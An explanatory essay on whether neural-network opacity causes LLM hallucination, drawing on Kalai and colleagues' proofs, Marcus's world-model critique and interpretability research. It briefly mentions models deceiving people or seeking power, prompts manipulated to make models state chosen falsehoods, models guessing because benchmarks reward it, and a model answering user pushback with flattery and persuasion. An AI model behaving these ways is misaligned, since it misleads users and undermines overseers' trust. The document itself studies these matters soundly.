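# Do opaque neural architectures cause hallucination in large language models?

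## What is being claimed, and how a cause is tested

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. Each one is a neural network, a very large calculation whose numbers a computer has adjusted using huge amounts of text, and it writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Much of the fluent text these programs write is true, but some of it contains falsehoods that researchers call hallucinations, such as a wrong date, an invented book title or a legal precedent that no court set.

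People disagree about why large language models hallucinate. One explanation is that the networks are opaque. On this view, nobody can follow how billions of numbers turn a question into an answer, so nothing keeps the answer true. Judging that claim requires some knowledge of how a model produces an answer, a definition of "opaque", and a way to tell a cause from a mere correlation.

### How a language model writes

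One question serves as the example throughout. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author. They told it to answer with a day and month, and only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01, all of which are wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

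The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes how a language model produces an output like "03-07". The software first cuts the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. Each layer of the network combines the numbers it receives with its own learned numbers, called weights, and passes on the result. The last layer gives a probability for every token that could come next. In the textbook's example, "So long and thanks for" is followed by "all" with probability 0.44 and "the" with probability 0.33. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, until the network produces a special token that ends the answer.

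Decoding is the rule that picks each token. It can always take the most probable token, or it can sample, drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often less probable tokens are chosen. If the network had spread its probability over many dates, one would expect sampling to produce three different dates on three attempts. All three are well-formed dates, and no step in the loop compares them with a record of births.

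A language model's weights are numbers that stay the same from one question to the next, while its activations are numbers it computes anew for each input. As Jurafsky and Martin point out, a prompt changes only the activations, so whatever a model picks up during a conversation is lost when the conversation ends.

Training sets the weights in two main stages. During pretraining, the network predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, most of it from the web, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the right token more probable. The resulting base model learns grammar and also facts, because "Virginia Woolf" is a good prediction after "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is". But, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) stresses, the text has no labels that mark statements as true or false. The network can learn from a thousand sentences about other people's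 birthdays that a date follows "was born on", but it can't learn Kalai's birthday from them.

A base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. When researchers asked an early GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it output a similar request about the theory of gravity. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it first on instructions paired with good responses, then on pairs of responses in which people or other models preferred one, and then on problems such as mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reward correct ones. The preference stage only ranks answers, so a preferred answer can still be false. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a pair in which the preferred reply to a question about ketchup falsely states that Americans call all processed food in bottles "smoothies". They write that such data still seem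 to help as long as the preferred reply is better than the rejected one. A model can also learn to abstain during post-training, for example by answering "I don't know" when someone asks for an obscure birthday.

Researchers can record and study the activations behind an answer, most commonly with a probe, a small classifier trained to read some property from the activations. In the birthday case, they would collect activations from many questions whose answers they had already marked right or wrong, train the probe to tell the two groups apart, and then apply it to the activations behind "03-07". A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. Bau Lab's *Tutorial* on these methods therefore tells students to confirm any finding by intervening on the network. Steering means changing the activations while the model runs to see what its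 behaviour depends on. Potts also warns in *Analysis methods in NLP* that a very powerful probe can find patterns that exist in the probe and not in the model.

### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible statement by a language model that is false, or that its given source does not support. OpenAI's definition covers only plausible but false statements. Kalai and colleagues mention a common alternative, which covers any output not grounded in the training data or the prompt. In *Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Brunello (2026) traces the term to machine translation, where it meant fluent output with no connection to the source sentence. He finds that the field still lacks a quantitative definition.

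Whether hallucination is inevitable can depend on how it is defined. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, reports a proof that every computable language model must hallucinate, whatever its architecture or training data. OpenAI denies that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain when uncertain. These positions conflict less than they seem to. In the proof, any departure from the one correct output is a hallucination, including "I don't know" when the correct output is a date. OpenAI counts only false statements. The narrower definition is the relevant one in a dispute about why models state falsehoods.

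A factual error, such as "03-07", is a hallucination that contradicts facts about the world. A faithfulness error contradicts the text that the model was given. In Brunello's example, a model receives a passage that gives the Eiffel Tower's height as 330 metres (1,083 feet) and answers that it is 1,083 metres tall. If a user pasted in a short biography of Kalai with his date of birth and the model output a different date, that would also be a faithfulness error. The difference affects the search for causes because, in a faithfulness error, the right answer was in the model's input, so a gap in its training can't be the whole explanation.

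Many papers use an older pair of terms, "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", for roughly this purpose, but define them differently. Brunello calls a hallucination extrinsic when the source text can neither confirm nor refute it, while Kalai and colleagues use the term for one that contradicts the training data or external reality.

A model may instead repeat an error in its source. If the pasted biography had the wrong date and the model copied it, the answer would be faithful to the biography but false, and so a factual error on a strict reading. The biography would explain the error. Similarly, a model can repeat a mistake in its training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, accept that falsehoods in the training data can cause hallucinations, but they set that cause aside and analyse training data free of errors.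 The interesting cases are those where the model produces a falsehood that was in neither its source nor its training data.

Hallucination also differs from lying. On the usual account, a liar asserts something he believes to be false in order to make someone else believe it. A hallucination is defined by its mismatch with the world or the source, regardless of the speaker's beliefs or aims. Kalai and colleagues instead compare a hallucinating model to a student who bluffs in an exam, writing "September 30" with little confidence because a blank is sure to score nothing. That comparison also needs care, since Jurafsky and Martin warn that words such as "understand" and "intend" suggest a kind of agency that language models do not have. They treat "learn" and "forget" as convenient shorthand.

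The word "hallucination" has the same problem. In psychiatry it means a perception-like experience without an external stimulus, and a language model that outputs a wrong birthday has not perceived anything. Tshilidzi Marwala, in United Nations University's *The Concern Around Saying AI 'Hallucinates'* (2025), objects that the metaphor makes a prediction error look like a mysterious glitch in an emerging mind and takes the blame off the developers. He proposes several replacements, including "model confabulation". In medicine, confabulation means filling a gap in memory with invented material, without intent to deceive, which is closer to what happened with Kalai's birthday. But that term also comes from human psychology, and "hallucination" remains the standard term in the research.

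### Opacity, and what it is not

People call a system opaque when they cannot follow how it gets from input to output, so opacity is relative to an observer. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009) calls a process opaque to a person at a particular time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning the parts that bear on what one can know from the result. The process is *essentially* opaque to someone whose nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys held that simulations are essentially opaque to humans because the computations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce.

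A process can therefore become less opaque without changing, because somebody has invented a better tool for studying it. Humphreys also recalls an old question about whether users of a scientific instrument need to know what happens between input and output to know that the display is accurate. People trusted thermometers, for example, long before most of them could have explained how one works.

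Jenna Burrell's *How the machine "thinks"* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity in machine-learning systems. A company or a state may keep the workings secret. The person inspecting them may lack the technical skill to understand them. Or the system may be so large, and its way of computing so unlike human reasoning, that even an expert with full access cannot follow it. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* points out that Burrell never defines opacity itself, and it treats the third kind as a variant of Humphreys's notion of opacity.

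DeepSeek-V3 shows how the three kinds of opacity differ. Anyone can download its weights, so secrecy about them does not cause its wrong answers. Most of its users lack the skill to interpret the weights. Even an engineer who knows the design thoroughly cannot trace by hand how its 600 billion weights made 3 July the favoured answer. The argument about hallucination depends on this last kind, opacity of scale.

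The phrase "opaque neural architecture" conflates several things. An architecture is the design of a network's layers and connections, which engineers fix before training begins. The weights are the numbers set during training, and they can be quite different in two networks with the same architecture. The training objective is the quantity that the weights are adjusted to raise or lower, such as the probability of the correct next token. Opacity depends partly on all of these, since a network with ten weights is easier to follow than one with billions, but also on the observer.

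Each can change while others stay the same. Post-training keeps the architecture but introduces new objectives, which change the weights and therefore the answers. Publishing a secret model's weights makes it less opaque without changing its answers. Kalai and colleagues' 2025 analysis of training does not rely on the transformer, the architecture behind most current models, although they allow that a particular architecture can add errors of its own. Their 2026 paper assigns different causes to different mistakes. It attributes miscounting the letters in a word to a poor representation of the problem inside the model, and getting a birthday wrong to the absence of any pattern in the data from which the model could have worked out the date. DeepSeek-V3 made both mistakes and was equally opaque in both cases.

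### What would show a cause

A factor is a cause of an outcome if changing it, with everything else held fixed, changes the outcome. In the birthday example, an experimenter could add a page with Kalai's correct date to the prompt and keep the model, the question and the decoding rule the same. If the model then answered correctly, the missing information was a cause of the error.

Kalai and colleagues ran an intervention of this sort on four leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. It kept the first answer if they did and abstained otherwise. Errors fell for all four models without any change to their weights. The number of correct answers also fell, because some of the discarded ones had been right. Comparing two models from different companies would have shown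 much less, since such models differ in size, training data and post-training at once.

Most outcomes have more than one cause, but a root cause of hallucination is a factor whose removal would prevent most hallucinations while leaving a system that still answers the questions it could answer before. The second condition is needed because, as Kalai and colleagues note, a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors. Without that condition, the ability to answer questions at all would count as a root cause.

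Three tests apply these definitions to opacity.

1. Does hallucination occur without opacity? If a system whose every step a person can follow still produces plausible falsehoods, then opacity is not necessary for them. It might still contribute in large networks, in the way that a fire can start without a match and matches still start fires.

2. Does hallucination vary while opacity stays constant? If equally unreadable models, or one model under different conditions, hallucinate at very different rates, something other than opacity accounts for the difference. Opacity could remain a background condition that all of them share, so this test bears mainly on the claim that it is the *root* cause.

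3. Does making a model readable, and changing nothing else, alter its answers? This is the direct intervention on opacity, and the hardest to carry out cleanly. An engineer who replaces a network with a simpler and more readable one has changed the architecture and the weights as well. One who reads a network's activations, finds a fault and repairs it has done two things, and the repair is what changes the answer. The clean version is to train a probe on DeepSeek-V3, learn from it as much as possible about how the network arrives at a date, and then ask for Kalai's birthday again with the same weights and the same decoding rule.

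## The argument from opacity, premise by premise

People who blame opacity for hallucination rarely spell out the steps between the two. Put in order, the argument seems to be this:

1. Nobody can read how a large neural network computes its answers.
2. What nobody can read, nobody can check or hold to the truth.
3. A system that nobody holds to the truth will state falsehoods.

Therefore opacity causes hallucination. For example, nobody can trace how DeepSeek-V3's weights led it to give Kalai's birthday as "03-07", so nobody could make sure the date was right, and it came out wrong.

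### Who makes the argument

The most direct statement in the research literature is in Deng, Li and colleagues' 2025 survey, *Explainable Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Models*: "A major contributing factor to hallucinations is the insufficient explainability in LLMs." They define explainability as a set of techniques for making a model's internal decisions more transparent, so the sentence literally means that a shortage of techniques is a major contributor to hallucinations. Their examples point to other causes. They attribute the answer that Shanghai is the capital of China to bad training data, and a recommendation of antibiotics for CJD, a fatal brain disease, to the limits of the model's medical knowledge.

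Opinion writers often mention opacity and hallucination together without clearly connecting them. In TechRadar's *I'm an AI engineer but I don't trust artificial intelligence yet*, the engineer complains that language models hallucinate and that they remain "black boxes". The commentator Bernard Marr offers hallucination as one of the clearest examples of behaviour that even a model's builders cannot always explain, which makes hallucination at most a symptom of opacity. Writing for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Henrique Fabretti Moraes calls language models "black boxes wrapped in probabilities and good intentions". But the causes he cites are limits on what any computable function can learn and how easily a manipulated prompt can make a transformer output a chosen falsehood.

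Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, is a more influential voice on opacity. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he writes that many of the risks of generative AI are "ultimately consequences of this opacity". His examples include models that deceive people or seek power, users who trick models into revealing dangerous knowledge, and lenders who can't use AI because the law requires them to explain their decisions. He does not mention hallucination. The closest he comes is to say that nobody knows precisely why a model "occasionally makes a mistake despite usually being accurate", and to hope that better interpretability, or understanding of a model's inner workings, would help developers "set bounds on the range of possible errors". Both remarks are about what people can know and guarantee. Business Today (2025) reported that he did discuss hallucination at two events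 in May 2025, saying he suspected that AI models hallucinate less than humans do, but "in more surprising ways".

Other surveys look for causes elsewhere. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, trace root causes through data collection, architecture design and inference, when a finished model produces text. Cossio sorts the causes into data, model and prompt factors, and lists interpretability among the human factors that affect how people perceive hallucinations. The philosopher Kristina Šekrst (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?*, raises the black-box problem while discussing causes, but she claims that we lack clear insight into why specific hallucinations emerge, which is compatible with almost any view of what causes them.

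### What the premises establish

The first premise is less true than it used to be. Amodei reports that researchers at Anthropic found more than 30 million "features" in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024. A feature is a combination of neurons that corresponds to a concept people can recognise, such as hedging or hesitating. Researchers have also traced a few answers step by step. When someone asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas activated one for Texas, which together with "capital" led to "Austin". But Amodei thought that even a small model might hold a billion concepts or more, so the features found would be a small fraction of the total. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory and mechanisms, describes methods for characterising what a whole model has learned, attributing a single answer to particular inputs or activations, and reverse-engineering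 specific circuits. The premise should therefore be narrowed to the claim that nobody can interpret the whole of a large network, which is still a reason for concern.

The second premise conflates inspecting a model's mechanism with comparing its output with the facts. Anyone can check "03-07" against a birth certificate without understanding DeepSeek-V3. Šekrst notes that human cognition is opaque too, and schools test pupils without looking into their brains.

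Checking outputs, though, covers only the questions that somebody thought to ask. An article for BCS, the British professional body for computing, uses this limitation to argue for "neurosymbolic" AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logical rules. Its author wants developers to impose requirements on verifiable descriptions of a network's parts, instead of hoping that tests or human feedback will catch every bug. Users also can't rely on asking the model to check itself. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a Harvard study in which professionals from Boston Consulting Group tried to expose mistakes in a model's output. The more they pushed back, the more the model responded with flattery and other persuasion techniques. A defensible version of the premise is therefore that nobody can guarantee all of a network's answers without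 reading the network.

The third premise doesn't follow from that version. Without a guarantee, we don't know whether the system is reliable, but it may be, just as a bridge that no engineer has inspected may stand for a century. The argument appears to work because it uses "hold to the truth" in two senses. In the second premise, the phrase means that a person verifies the system. In the third, it has to mean that something in how the system came about ties its answers to the facts, since a system needs that to avoid falsehoods.

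Whether people can understand a system doesn't determine whether facts constrain it. When a program grades a model's answers to mathematics problems during post-training, the facts constrain the network even though people still can't read it. Conversely, a person can follow every rule of a horoscope generator even though none of the rules has anything to do with what will happen next week. Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations "need not be mysterious" and derive them from situations in which a model can't distinguish incorrect statements from facts. Their derivation doesn't depend on whether people can interpret the model's weights.

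To save the argument, its defenders have to explain how people's inability to understand a network affects what the network outputs. The sources suggest three readings. On the literal reading, this inability itself causes the errors. On the storage reading, "opaque" describes how networks store facts, which are spread across the weights with no record to look up. On the repair reading, the errors have another cause, but opacity keeps developers from finding and fixing it.

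### Two thought experiments against the literal reading

Suppose somebody published a complete explanation of DeepSeek-V3 that accounted for every weight and that anyone could follow with a month's study. If a user then asked for Kalai's birthday again, with the same prompt, decoding rule and random draw, the model would give the same wrong answer, even though it was no longer opaque. Its answer depends on the prompt, the weights and perhaps a random number, not on how well anyone understands the calculation.

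Something like this has happened on a small scale. In the 1990s the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus trained simple three-layer networks to output whatever number they received as input. He presented the numbers in binary and trained the networks only on even ones. They then failed on odd numbers, giving 14 for 15, for example (Marcus, 2018, *Deep Learning*). Even numbers in binary end in 0, so no training example required a final 1. Anyone can understand this explanation, but a network with those weights will still answer 14 for 15.

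A defender of the literal reading might reply that "opacity" refers to something inside the network and not just to our ignorance of it. One candidate, described by Amodei, is *superposition*, in which networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so that most individual neurons respond to an incoherent mixture of words and ideas. This makes networks hard to read, and it could conceivably also make them err, if concepts that share neurons interfere with one another. But then superposition would be a common cause of the errors and the unreadability. With the overnight explanation, we would fully understand the superposition, but neither it nor any errors it produces would change.

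The second thought experiment keeps the opacity and removes the errors. Imagine a machine that contains a table of birthdays copied from an accurate register. The table is encrypted, and the key is in a chip that nobody can open. Given a name, the machine decrypts one entry and prints the date, or prints "no record" if there is no entry. Nobody who opens the machine can understand its contents, but its output is never wrong.

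One objection is that the table's builder could read it, whereas nobody has ever been able to read a large language model. This is true, but the table's accuracy does not depend on anyone being able to read it. If the builder died and the original register burned, nobody alive could read the table, yet its answers would be as accurate as before, because their accuracy depends on how the dates got in. Somebody did have to get the dates right at some point, but they did so by copying a reliable source, and encrypting the table afterwards made no difference.

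A better objection is that a lookup table only repeats what is in it, while language models have to generalise because people want them to answer questions that nobody has written down. Perhaps opacity is harmful only in systems that generalise. The thought experiment can't exclude this. It refutes only the claim that whatever is unreadable must be unreliable, and a factor that is not sufficient for an effect may still contribute to it. But anyone who makes this objection has to explain *how* opacity contributes, and the overnight explanation has already excluded the simplest possibility, that opacity affects the answer directly.

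### The repair reading, and whether an enabling condition can be a root cause

Most of those who blame opacity argue, once they go into detail, that it makes hallucinations harder to fix, not that it causes them. Deng and colleagues write that a lack of interpretability mechanisms "hinders the detection, diagnosis, and mitigation of hallucinations". According to an article on neurosymbolic AI from City St George's, a London university, models reason in ever more steps, so programmers find it increasingly difficult to see what is going wrong and correct it. *Why AI Models Hallucinate and How to Fix Them*, from the Canadian research institute Mila, makes a similar point about safety measures that only filter inputs and outputs, saying that this "black box" approach "fails to address the root cause of hallucinations". Here "black box" refers to the safety approach, and the researchers look for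 the root cause in the model's internal processing.

This reading supplies the best reply to the overnight explanation. A defender can grant that the next answer stays the same but object that the thought experiment starts too late. Had developers been able to read their networks all along, they would have noticed during training that the model produced some dates without any learned information to support them. They would have trained it differently, and it would have answered "I don't know" when asked about Kalai. On this view, opacity is an enabling condition because the false date would not have survived without it, even though opacity did not produce the date.

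The reply is plausible, but it depends on much more than readability. Reading the network would have to reveal the fault, and developers would have to know a remedy and want to apply it. The birthday example shows how each of these conditions might fail. If the training text never made the date learnable, reading the weights won't uncover it. Reading might still show that the model has no basis for an answer, but asking three times and getting three different dates already showed that without looking inside the network.

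The argument also assumes that developers would want to apply the remedy. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist because most evaluations penalise uncertain responses, and that only changing how the leading benchmarks are scored can fix this. If they are right, a developer who understood every weight would still have a commercial reason to release a model that guesses.

Amodei's own account of interpretability fits the repair reading well. He compares it to an MRI scan, which a doctor uses first to choose a drug and then to see whether the drug is working. He also advises developers to be very hesitant to train production models directly on what interpretability tools show, because training a model to look healthy on the scan would make the scan worthless as an independent check. So good tools can guide the fix, but the fix itself has to come from some change in training or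 design.

Whether an enabling condition can be a root cause depends partly on what one uses the term for. After a train crash, investigators may blame a missed inspection more than the crack in the rail. This is reasonable, because cracks are bound to appear and inspections would have caught most of them. Someone could similarly blame opacity, arguing that errors are bound to appear in any large learned system and that developers who could see inside would catch most of them.

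If a root cause has to be something whose removal would prevent most hallucinations, opacity qualifies only if developers who could read their models would then eliminate most hallucinations, and could not do so by other means. Whether both conditions hold is an empirical question. The answer depends on how much researchers can fix by examining a model's internals, compared with what they can achieve through better data, grading or decoding.

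Even with such a result, the missing inspection wouldn't explain why this rail cracked and the next one held. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3 is just as opaque when it gets a famous person's birthday right as when it gets Kalai's wrong, so opacity can't explain the difference between the two answers. Opacity would also enable every other fault on Amodei's list just as well. The repair reading can support at most the claim that opacity helps hallucinations persist, which leaves open where they come from.

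### The storage reading and Marcus's missing world model

The storage reading does offer an origin for hallucination, and Marcus gives its clearest version in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world* (2025). He observes that nobody can point to the place in a language model that stores all its information about a certain Mr Thompson, or to the procedure that updates it. This is part of what Marcus means by calling a model a black box. Language models have no table of countries in which to look up the population of Togo, so they reconstruct an answer from fragments of text. Marcus concludes that this "is why they hallucinate."

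But lacking a record is different from being unreadable. The encrypted table has a record for every person, yet nobody can read it. In the Dallas example, researchers could follow the steps to "Austin" without finding a table of state capitals. The storage reading is therefore a hypothesis about how networks hold facts, not about whether people can read them. Researchers can test it by giving a model an external store and seeing whether its errors fall.

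The missing record is part of Marcus's larger complaint that language models lack a *world model*, by which he means a persistent, stable and updatable internal representation of some set of things in the world. A video game has one, with a map and the location of every character. So does a traditional chess program, which tracks the piece on each square. Developers of language models chose not to build explicit world models, hoping that something equivalent would emerge from training on large amounts of text. Marcus attributes much of what is wrong with these systems to "that design choice".

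One of Marcus's examples is a machine-written biography of his friend Harry Shearer, the American comedian, that called him British and invented a name for the character he played in *This Is Spinal Tap*. Both facts are easy to find on Wikipedia, so rarity is not an obvious explanation. In *Why DO large language models hallucinate?* (2025), Marcus compares the model's writing to the party game Mad Libs, in which players fill the blanks in a ready-made sentence. The template needs a nationality, and the model fills in "British" because that word often occurs near words for entertainers. He explains the whole error this way, without mentioning opacity.

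In 2018 he had already listed insufficient transparency and poor integration with prior knowledge as separate items among ten problems with deep learning. He wrote that how much the lack of transparency mattered in the long run "remains unclear", but that transparency could be crucial for debugging, which again fits the repair reading. In his more recent essay, he does ask for world models that are "interpretable" as well as adequate and up to date. But interpretability would not have corrected the error about Shearer's nationality, whereas an accurate record that the system reliably used would have.

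Chess separates the two properties neatly. Marcus describes a game in which ChatGPT moved its queen over a knight, although it could explain perfectly well that the rules forbid this. The leading chess program, Stockfish, also relies on a neural network, which it uses to judge positions. Ordinary code generates the candidate moves from an explicit model of the board, and that code keeps the moves legal whether or not anyone can read the network. (The ChatGPT game dates from mid-2025, so it illustrates the argument better than it measures current models.)

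Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, also blame the design. They go further than Marcus and call hallucination a structural outcome of the transformer architecture that added tools can mask but never resolve. If either view is right, hallucination has an architectural cause, and even a fully legible transformer would hallucinate.

Marcus's diagnosis is open to dispute on its own terms. A database helps only if the system sticks to it, and Marcus cites a benchmark in which models received the relevant CNN articles but still hallucinated on 15 to 60 per cent of the questions. He would say we should expect this of a system with no stable model of what it has read, but it means that giving a system access to a record is not enough to prevent hallucination.

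Ben Levinstein, a philosopher at the University of Illinois, doubts that language models lack world models altogether. He told Communications of the ACM that they form "abstracted hypotheses about how some components of the world work", which help them predict text. These partial models seem to improve accuracy without preventing egregious mistakes. Marcus grants one solid case, a network that appeared to track the board in Othello. But MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* (2024) describes a model that gave almost perfect driving directions in New York City without forming an accurate map of the streets. The researchers discovered that the map was wrong, but discovering this did not correct it.

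## Rare and missing facts in the training data

Marcus blames hallucination on the way language models represent facts. A rival explanation is that models could not have learned some facts from their training text, even if every sentence in it is true. Kalai and colleagues note that an algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs in photographs, but not to give each pet's birthday. Spelling is also learnable because the same patterns recur throughout the training text, and large models rarely misspell words. A person's birthday, such as Kalai's, can't be worked out from such patterns.

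This doesn't yet explain why a model would output a false date instead of no date. A model that always outputs "I don't know" never errs. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that recites random documents from true training text never errs either. But neither model achieves the goal of pretraining, which is to match the distribution of the text as a whole, meaning which statements occur in it and how often. A model that matched this distribution perfectly wouldn't err, but it would need a prohibitive amount of data. The explanation therefore requires a proof that a model that matches the distribution well, after training on a limited amount of true text, will still produce falsehoods.

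### From writing statements to checking them

Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang (preprint 2025; *Nature* 2026) prove it by relating writing to a yes-or-no task. They divide all plausible statements into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. In the *is-it-valid* problem, a classifier labels one statement at a time as valid or an error. Half of the statements come from the same distribution as the training text, which they assume to be free of errors. The other half are picked uniformly at random from E.

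Any language model can serve as the classifier, because it gives every statement x a probability, p̂(x). The rule is to label a statement valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of statements in E, and to label it an error otherwise. Let err_iiv be the probability that this classifier mislabels a statement, and let err be the probability that the model produces an error when it generates text. Then every language model satisfies

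err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors, which is tiny when errors far outnumber valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between two totals for the statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|: their total probability under the model and their total probability under the training distribution.

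The proof handles the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. When the classifier accepts a false statement, the model must have given that statement a probability above 1/|E|, because otherwise the classifier would have rejected it. The statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model generates it more than twice as often as it appears there.

The classifier may reject some true statements because their probabilities are too low. If these statements make up a share q of the training distribution, they make up q/2 of the test. A well-calibrated model must give statements at or below the threshold a total probability within δ of q. True statements account for at most |V|/|E| of this total, because there are at most |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. The rest must go to false statements. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

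In a toy example, 1,000 people each have one true birthday and 364 false ones, so |V| = 1,000, |E| = 364,000 and |V|/|E| is about 0.003. Each person is equally likely to come up, but the training sample covers only 800 of them.

| What the model does | err | err_iiv | δ | Lower bound on err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads its probability evenly over all 365,000 statements | 0.997 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.997 |
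| Gives the right dates for the 800 people, and spreads the remaining 0.2 evenly over every date for the other 200 | 0.199 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.197 |
| Gives the right dates for the 800 people and never mentions the other 200 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | below 0 |

The model in the bottom row makes no errors, but only because all its output is about the 800 people, who account for 80 per cent of the text. This mismatch is more extreme in a model that always outputs "I don't know". In general, a model that lacks some of the facts can avoid errors only by being miscalibrated.

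Pretraining discourages a large δ because it minimises cross-entropy, the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text. Kalai and colleagues consider multiplying the probabilities of all the statements above the threshold by a common factor, then rescaling all probabilities so that they sum to 1. When the factor is 1, the slope of the loss with respect to it has magnitude δ. So if δ isn't zero, changing the factor slightly in one direction would lower the loss, which means training hasn't reached a minimum.

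The proof does not depend on transformers or next-word prediction. p̂ can be any probability distribution over statements, and Kalai and colleagues also apply the result to models that reason or search the web. The proof holds whether or not anyone can read p̂. The model in the middle row of the table is a list of 800 birthdays plus a uniform guess. A person could write it out on paper, yet a fifth of its output is false. Hallucination can therefore occur without opacity, at least in principle.

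### Facts that appear only once

Turning this into a prediction about real training data requires knowing how many facts the data leave out. Alan Turing found a way to use the things seen only once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen. If a naturalist has recorded 1,000 plants, and 200 of them belong to species that she has recorded only once, the chance that the next plant will be a new species is about one in five.

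Kalai and colleagues apply this to what they call arbitrary facts. Each prompt c, such as a request for somebody's birthday, has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others, and a set E_c of wrong answers. "I don't know" counts as valid. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of prompts that the training data answer exactly once, divided by N, the number of training examples. Whatever the training algorithm, with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

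err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers for any prompt. The term with N allows for sampling error, since the singleton rate only estimates how much is missing from the training data.

Kalai and colleagues prove the theorem by imagining that the birthdays of people missing from the training data are drawn at random after training ends. They can do this because the training algorithm received no information about those birthdays. Whatever probabilities the model has learned, the is-it-valid classifier will on average mislabel half of the test statements about these people. The general bound implies that a model with these classification mistakes also generates errors.

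Suppose 20 per cent of the training examples are birthdays that appear only once, so that sr = 0.2. Each birthday has 364 wrong alternatives, so the second term is 2/364, or about 0.005. With N = 10,000 training examples, the sampling term is (35 + 55.3)/100, or about 0.90. The bound is far below zero, so it places no limit on the error rate until it becomes positive at roughly 330,000 examples. With N = 100 million, the sampling term falls to 0.015, and the model's error rate must be at least 0.18 − δ.

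The theorem also has a converse. Kalai and colleagues describe an algorithm that memorises every answer in the data, abstains at the rate found in the data, and otherwise picks uniformly among the possible answers. It is perfectly calibrated, and in the case with 100 million examples its error rate would be at most about 0.20. So the singleton rate nearly determines the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve.

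The memorising algorithm gets every singleton right and errs only on people who never appeared in the training data, so this result doesn't imply that models get singletons wrong. Real networks often have to be trained on a fact several times before they can reproduce it, so they may do worse. Kalai and colleagues report that follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the link between singletons, calibration and hallucination.

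An earlier theorem, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), did not include prompts or abstentions. One version of its bound weakened as the training corpus grew, which left open the possibility that enough data would eliminate hallucination. Under the same assumptions, *Innovation* (Das and Srivastava, 2026) shows that more data alone can't do this. It defines innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data, and proves that a model that innovates will, with high probability, also hallucinate. Giving up calibration doesn't help unless the model also stops innovating.

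They assume that true statements are a tiny fraction of all possible ones and that every statement missing from the data is equally likely to be true. The second assumption is reasonable for strangers' birthdays, but not for arithmetic, where a model can learn a pattern and correctly complete a sum it has never encountered. The framework also defines truth only by the source, so for a model trained on a sample of Wikipedia, any statement absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, even if it is correct.

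### What real training runs show

Language models can be less accurate on facts that rarely appear in their training data. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents relevant to individual trivia questions. For the question of where the poet Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, a large model with public training data, answered 25 per cent of questions correctly when about ten documents were relevant and more than 55 per cent when 10,000 were.

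These counts are rough. When the researchers checked one document for each of 300 questions by hand, only a third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27 per cent contained something relevant. Rare questions are probably not just harder, since people given the necessary background text did best on the questions with the fewest documents.

Kandpal and colleagues then trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a web corpus. They took 100 questions from each band of document counts, deleted every document they had linked to those questions, and trained a second model on the remainder. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that had originally had few, so the deletion made little difference there.

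This intervention comes close to identifying a cause, because both networks had the same architecture and were equally opaque, but the facts available to them differed. However, the deletions removed about 30 per cent of the corpus, and the second model trained for correspondingly fewer steps. That made it slightly worse in general, which may account for some of the drop.

Accuracy also rose greatly, especially on rare facts, when Kandpal and colleagues gave a family of smaller trained models the Wikipedia passage containing the answer.

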